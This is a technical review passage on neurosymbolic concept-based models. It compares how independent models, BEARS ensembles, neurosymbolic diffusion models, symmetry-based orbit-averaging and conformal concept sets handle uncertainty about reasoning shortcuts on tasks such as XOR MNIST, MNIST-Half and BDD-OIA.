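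## Can one expressive model replace the ensemble?

A single model can represent the same uncertainty as an ensemble if it can represent dependencies between concepts, which most neurosymbolic predictors cannot. In published tests, one such model, based on diffusion, was better calibrated than BEARS on digit tasks and slightly worse on driving scenes. It doesn't require choosing an ensemble size, but it needs its own reward for uncertainty and many samples per prediction. Two methods from 2026 work on already trained models. One computes an even split from the symmetries of the rules, and the other returns a set of concept vectors that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Both can also be applied to an ensemble.

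### Independent concepts and XOR MNIST

Under the independence assumption, a model's concepts are statistically independent of one another given the input:

P(c | x) = Π_i P(c_i | x)

The assumption makes it much faster to add up the probabilities of all concept vectors that lead to a label. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks normally rely on it.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, tested its effect on XOR MNIST. Each input is a pair of images of a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ. One network classifies both images, so the only shortcut reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. All 20 training runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them learned the swapped digits. Nine runs got nearly every digit right and eleven got nearly every digit wrong, all with high confidence,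 so the average concept accuracy was 45% and the average concept ECE 55%.

An independent model cannot hedge between the two readings without damaging its labels. Suppose the images show different digits, and let a and b be the probabilities that the model gives to "1" for the left and right image. The correct label then has probability

a · (1 − b) + (1 − a) · b

This is a weighted average of 1 − b and b, with weights a and 1 − a. It can equal 1 only if every term with a positive weight equals 1. Since b and 1 − b cannot both be 1, a must be 0 or 1, and b must be the other value. If the model splits its probability evenly, with a = b = ½, the correct label gets a probability of ½. Even 90% confidence in each digit lowers the label's probability to 0.82.

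A mixture of two independent models, one for each reading, avoids the problem because both members still predict the correct label. This is why BEARS can be shortcut-aware even though each of its members assumes independence.

### When an independent model can be aware

Two theorems by van Krieken and colleagues describe the exceptions. Both assume that the concepts are yes-or-no and that the model can compute any function of the input, so a larger network would not help. Given a set of solutions, a type of model is weakly aware if it can represent at least one mixture that gives every solution a positive weight, and completely aware if it can represent every mixture of them.

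Theorem 7 shows that weak awareness is possible only if, for each true concept vector, the confusion set fixes the values of some concepts and contains every combination of the others. This is because the model multiplies the probabilities of the individual concept values, so a vector has positive probability exactly when all its values do. If the model gives some probability to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each concept can be 0 or 1, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) also get some probability.

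The simplified driving task and MNIST-Half both fail this test. In the driving task, an independent model that gives some probability to all three "stop" readings must also give some to "neither", which means "go". In MNIST-Half, an independent model that gives some probability to all three readings of the pair 2+3 must give some to all nine combinations.

An independent model is completely aware if and only if every confusion set contains either one vector or two vectors that differ in a single concept (Theorem 8). When two concepts are undetermined, complete awareness requires representing mixtures such as half the probability on (0, 0) and half on (1, 1), which an independent model cannot represent.

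For example, a label that equals the first concept and does not depend on the second meets both conditions. The model can then be certain of the first concept and give the second any probability. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules too trivial to matter in practice.

The theorems do not restrict a model with only one concept per input. A network that classifies a single digit can divide its probability among 3, 4 and 5 in any proportion, because there is no second concept whose value has to be coordinated with the first. Good results for single models on such tasks are therefore weak evidence for how they would do on tasks with several concepts.

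### The case that independence is harmless

The dispute began with van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, who argued that common training losses push independent models toward overconfidence. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute that overconfidence to an incomplete loss. For a rule that an input either satisfies (y = 1) or violates (y = 0), the usual loss is

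−[y = 1] · log p − [y = 0] · log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the input satisfies the rule. The 2024 analysis used only the first term, so the model never saw an input that broke the rule.

Their test, Traffic Lights MNIST, also uses pairs of images. A 1 means that a light is on and a 0 that it is off, and the rule is that the red and green lights are never both on. They trained two designs 20 times each:

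- Two separate networks, one for each light, gave independent probabilities. With the full loss, they learned to recognize the digits almost perfectly. Without the second term, they predicted "both off" for every input, even when both lights were on.
- One network took both images and chose among the four combinations. It gave most of its probability to the same combination for all three permitted inputs.

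The second result is an example of the winner-take-all effect, which Zombori and others had described earlier. Let S be the total probability of all permitted combinations. For a softmax output trained on −log S, a gradient step of size η on the output scores multiplies the ratio between two permitted combinations m and n by

exp[ η · ((1 − S) / S) · (p_m − p_n) ]

The factor is above 1 whenever p_m is larger than p_n, so a small random lead at the start of training grows.

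Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also dispute the claim that independence limits what a predictor can represent. DeepProbLog is a complete programming language, and a program can build any dependency from independent random choices.

### Why the two sides reach different results

van Krieken and colleagues reply that Traffic Lights MNIST has no shortcuts for a model that classifies each image separately. A violation means that both images show a 1, which teaches the model what a 1 looks like. In a permitted pair that contains a 1, the other image must then be a 0. XOR MNIST has no such anchor, and there the independent models learned the swap in 11 of 20 runs even though they trained on both labels. A missing loss term cannot explain that result.

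The two designs in the traffic-light experiment also differed in how many solutions they allowed. The rule is the driving rule with on and off exchanged, so a network that can map the four combinations freely has 27 solutions, while separate classifiers have only one. The experiment shows that classifying each image separately can rule out shortcuts, but it does not test whether an independent model can represent uncertainty when shortcuts remain.

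In DeepProbLog, the programmer has to write the extra random choices into the program. A hidden coin flip that selects one of two readings would work, but it would make the predictor a mixture, much like an ensemble. Benchmarks usually fix the program without such additions.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) list the belief that concepts must be independent as one of the field's misconceptions and call independence "a modelling choice". Both sides can accept this, because independence does no harm when the labels determine the concepts, and the theorems show that it prevents awareness of reasoning shortcuts in most tasks where they don't.

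### No single loss worked on both tasks

To see whether richer models can be aware, van Krieken and colleagues compared three designs on both tasks. The independent model uses one network for both digits. The joint model chooses among the four combinations. The autoregressive model predicts the left digit first and then the right digit given the left one:

P(c₁, c₂ | x) = P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | x, c₁)

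They trained each design with the ordinary label loss and with a uniform loss. The uniform loss is the KL divergence from an even split over all concept vectors that give the correct label:

KL(q ‖ p) = −(1/n_y) · Σ_c log [n_y · P(c | x)]

Here n_y is the number of concept vectors with label y, and the sum is over those vectors. The table gives percentages averaged over 20 runs, with standard deviations for the ECE.

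| Model and loss | Traffic Lights: label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE | XOR: label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 ± 49.6 |
| Independent, uniform | 70.6 | 46.3 | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 28.7 ± 0.0 |
| Joint, ordinary | 99.9 | 69.3 | 29.7 ± 6.1 | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 ± 15.5 |
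| Joint, uniform | 99.9 | 75.7 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 ± 5.8 |
| Autoregressive, ordinary | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 ± 49.7 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 99.8 | 88.8 | 15.0 ± 1.5 | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 ± 7.1 |

On XOR MNIST, the joint and autoregressive models became much better calibrated with the uniform loss and kept their label accuracy. The independent model learned nothing, because it minimizes that loss by giving every digit a probability of one half, whatever the image shows.

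The autoregressive model needed a different loss for each task. With the ordinary loss, it learned Traffic Lights MNIST perfectly but was as overconfident on XOR MNIST as the independent model. With the uniform loss, it was shortcut-aware on XOR MNIST, but its concept ECE on Traffic Lights MNIST was 15%, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary independent model. Choosing the right loss therefore requires knowing beforehand whether the task has shortcuts.

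The uniform loss fails on Traffic Lights MNIST because its target depends only on the label. Three of the four combinations are permitted, so the target gives each of them a third, and each light is "off" with a probability of two thirds. If all four combinations are equally common, a model that matches the target has an average confidence of 75%. The autoregressive model classified 89% of the digits correctly, so the gap between accuracy and confidence would be about 14 points, close to the measured ECE. Its main fault was probably too little confidence in digits it could recognize. The labels determine these digits only when training combines evidence from many pairs, which a target set separately for each label ignores.

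BEARS can do similar harm on tasks without shortcuts, but the table includes no ensemble, so it doesn't show which approach is safer.

Versions of the autoregressive model that combined the features of both images became overconfident in a single permitted combination on Traffic Lights MNIST, as the joint model did. The final version passes only a one-number summary of the left image to the classifier for the right image.

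### How a neurosymbolic diffusion model works

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* proposes a more general design that builds a concept vector in steps. Every concept starts out masked, meaning its value is hidden. The network predicts all the masked concepts from the input and the values revealed so far. The sampler then draws and reveals values for some of them, and the process repeats until no masks remain.

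Within each step, the predictions are independent, so the usual fast methods for computing label probabilities still work. The dependencies arise between steps. Suppose the images in XOR MNIST show a 0 and a 1. With both concepts masked, an aware network assigns probability one half to 0 and to 1 for each image. If the sampler reveals the left digit as 0, the network predicts 1 for the right digit, and if it reveals the left digit as 1, the network predicts 0. Half the samples are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0), and all give the correct label.

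No one supplies the true concepts during training, so the model proposes its own. For each example, it samples a concept vector that fits the label, masks part of it at random and then minimizes a loss with three terms:

- The concept term penalizes the network if it fails to restore the masked values.
- The label term penalizes it if the completed concepts are unlikely to give the correct label.
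- The entropy term rewards a wide spread among the proposed concept vectors.

A model that is certain of a single shortcut satisfies the first two terms perfectly. Only the entropy term favors awareness, so it has much the same role as the diversity reward in BEARS. This term has to be approximated, and the simpler version measures the spread of the concepts given the input alone. The other version also conditions on the correct label, which requires listing the concept vectors that match that label or representing them compactly.

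### Comparison with BEARS

The paper compares ten runs of the diffusion model with the stored results of five BEARS runs. All values are percentages.

| Task and measure | BEARS, DeepProbLog | BEARS, Semantic Loss | Diffusion, entropy given input | Diffusion, entropy given input and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half: label accuracy | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Concept accuracy | 43.3 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
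| Concept ECE | 36.8 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 4.6 |
| Label accuracy, new pairs | 6.3 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 28.3 |
| Concept ECE, new pairs | 37.9 | 36.0 | 32.8 | 11.2 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd: label accuracy | 92.0 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Concept accuracy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20.3 |
| Concept ECE | 28.8 | 34.5 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
| Label accuracy, new pairs | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Concept ECE, new pairs | 26.8 | 32.6 | 19.1 | 11.2 |

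The version that conditions on the label was far better calibrated than BEARS on both tasks. The other version was calibrated about as well as BEARS on MNIST-Half and moderately better on MNIST-Even-Odd. Much of the advantage therefore depends on how the entropy term is computed. The paper reports the same ECE for new pairs on both tasks, 11.17 ± 1.35, which looks like a copying error.

All three solutions fit the MNIST-Half labels equally well, so the labels cannot explain this model's higher concept accuracy. Its training apparently favors the intended solution on that dataset. On MNIST-Even-Odd, the model got at most a fifth of the digits right, so the MNIST-Half result is not a reason to expect similar gains elsewhere.

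On BDD-OIA, the two methods were close:

| Measure | DeepProbLog alone | BEARS | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Concept F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Concept ECE | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

These figures differ greatly from those in the original BEARS paper, which reported a mean concept ECE of 0.58 for BEARS. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* reports bugs in the earlier code for both measures and recomputes both measures from the stored runs. With the corrected figures, BEARS still reduces the ECE by more than half, and there is no longer reason to think it does worse than assigning every concept a probability of one half.

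The diffusion model also did better on digits in a test by another group. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* compares the methods on single digits from 0 to 5, where the labels determine only the 0. The ECE for the ambiguous digits was 10.2% for the milder setting of BEARS, 4.9% for a diffusion model trained for 4 epochs, and 2.1% after 40 epochs. However, when the task was to decide whether exactly one of two digits is odd, 2 of 20 diffusion models still had not learned the labels after 100 epochs.

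### What replaces the choice of ensemble size

The diffusion model requires other choices instead. The most delicate is the weight of the entropy term. Too high a weight slows training, and too low a weight leaves the model overconfident. The paper recommends values from 0.002 to 2 and used 1.6 for the digit tasks and 2.0 for BDD-OIA. It describes choosing the weight by balancing accuracy against calibration. If that means concept calibration, the search needed concept labels, which the tuning method for BEARS does not need.

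Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the model's uncertainty more precise. The experiments drew 1,000 concept vectors per input, which gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points when the true probability is one half. With 8 samples, the minimum that the paper recommends for predicting labels, the standard error is 18 points. Revealing 21 concepts one at a time for 1,000 samples takes 21,000 network evaluations per BDD-OIA image, while a BEARS ensemble of twenty models needs twenty. Each evaluation takes little compute because a separate network has already extracted the image features, and many can run in parallel.

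Training used up to 1,024 samples for each of two estimates and ran for 500 epochs on the digit tasks. Individual experiments took 1 to 17 hours on an older graphics card. The paper does not time BEARS on the same hardware, so it is unclear which method takes longer to train.

Users also have to decide how to turn samples into an answer. The standard method computes a label from each sample and takes the most common label. Another method takes the most common value of each digit separately, then adds those values. This raised accuracy on new MNIST-Half pairs from 28% to 33%, but lowered it from 99% to 60% on the kinds of pairs seen in training, because it ignores which digit values occur together in the samples.

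The main advantage of diffusion may be scale. On a route-planning task with a 30 × 30 map, where the concepts are the costs of the 900 cells, the model found a shortest path 97.4% of the time. With five possible costs per cell, an ensemble could list only a tiny fraction of the 5⁹⁰⁰ combinations. However, the task tested accuracy, not awareness of reasoning shortcuts, and the method relies on either labels that split into parts or rules with a compact representation.

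### An even split computed from symmetry

For some tasks, the even split can be computed directly. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* starts from the one-to-one renamings of concept vectors that never change the label. These form a group G. The method, orbit-averaging, applies every renaming g to the prediction of one trained model and averages the results:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) · Σ_g p(g⁻¹ · c | x)

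For XOR MNIST, the group contains two renamings, one that leaves both digits alone and one that flips both. If the model is certain of (0, 1), the average assigns probability one half to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Averaging takes no extra training and only one run of the network.

The method never changes the label probabilities, because each renaming only moves probability between concept vectors with the same label. It also always splits probability evenly among all vectors that the renamings can turn into one another. On the single-digit task, it lowered the ECE for the ambiguous digits from 58.8% to 1.3%.

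On the odd-or-even task, orbit-averaging reached an ECE of 1.3%, while two plain ensembles of ten members scored 58.9% and 0.5%. The ECE exaggerates the difference between these ensembles. Of the 20 members, 11 had learned the shortcut, and one ensemble was evenly split, so the other must have had six members with the shortcut and four without. The uneven ensemble's average prediction gave the wrong reading a probability of about 60%. Its entropy was 97% of the maximum, but its accuracy was close to zero and its ECE close to 60% because the slight majority was wrong on nearly every image. When the readings are nearly tied, entropy is a better measure of awareness.

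The guarantees depend on using the right group. When the group wrongly made the digit 0 interchangeable with 1 and 2, label accuracy fell from 99.6% to 83.5%, although the ECE for the ambiguous digits stayed below 1%. Checking label accuracy can therefore reveal a group that is too large, but one that is too small is harder to notice because it leaves the model overconfident about some ambiguous concepts without affecting the labels.

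Shortcuts that merge concepts are a more basic limit on orbit-averaging, because a merging map is not a one-to-one renaming. This does no harm in the driving task, where averaging over the six ways to rearrange the three "stop" vectors already gives each vector a third of the probability. In MNIST-Half, however, both shortcuts merge digits, and the only one-to-one renaming of the digits that preserves every training sum is the identity, so orbit-averaging would leave an overconfident model unchanged. Rearranging whole pairs with the same sum would go too far, since it would split the probability evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0) even though the training data determine both digits.

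The method is easy to combine with an ensemble by averaging the members' joint predictions and then applying the renamings. The renamings leave every member's label probabilities unchanged, and the members only need to supply the readings that the symmetry does not cover, such as those that merge concepts. The paper suggests an ensemble or an expressive model for tasks where the symmetry is only partial, but it does not test the combination.

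### Sets that contain the true concepts

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, apply it to concepts and labels together. Their method, COCOCO, has three steps:

1. On a calibration set with known labels and concepts, measure how much probability the trained model gives to the true answers. Use these values to set a threshold for each concept and for the label.
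2. For a new input, keep every label and every concept value that passes its threshold, and combine the concept values into vectors.
3. Remove concept vectors whose label is not in the label set, and labels that no remaining concept vector supports.

If the label set misses the true label at most a fraction α of the time and the concept set misses the true concepts at most a fraction β, each final set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α − β. With both rates at 10%, that probability is at least 80%. The guarantee assumes that the rules are correct and complete and that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. It is an average over inputs, so it may fail for a rare concept, and it does not extend to new combinations such as 3+4 in MNIST-Half.

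On MNIST-Even-Odd, DeepProbLog's single best concept vector was right 13% of the time. An earlier conformal method, which revises only the labels, returned all 100 pairs of digits. COCOCO returned 12.1 pairs on average, and these included the true pair 90% of the time.

The rules seem to account for nearly all of that reduction. A sum in this task has eight possible digit pairs on average, and the label sets averaged 1.55 sums, which gives about 12.4 pairs. The final set therefore contained roughly every pair with a plausible sum. A model that is confidently wrong gives the true digits almost no probability, so the threshold has to be loose enough to admit nearly anything. The resulting sets are safe, but they are about twice as large as the six readings the solutions allow.

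The calibration data also need concept labels, which shortcut awareness is supposed to make unnecessary. Each concept can have its own labeled examples, but more are needed per concept as the number of concepts grows. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA and β = 10%, each concept gets an error rate of 0.1/21, so the threshold is meaningful only with at least 209 labeled examples per concept. In a simple task, far fewer labels could remove the shortcuts.

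An ensemble could make the conformal sets smaller. If three members have learned the three solutions of MNIST-Half, their average makes the true reading of 2+3 as probable as each of the two wrong ones. With a threshold set on whole pairs, the conformal set would contain exactly these three readings. A single model that had learned a shortcut would give the true pair a probability near zero, so the set would have to include many more pairs. Conformal prediction would also give the ensemble a guarantee that averaging alone does not. Bortolotti and colleagues say their method extends directly to richer concept distributions, but they tested it only with DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.
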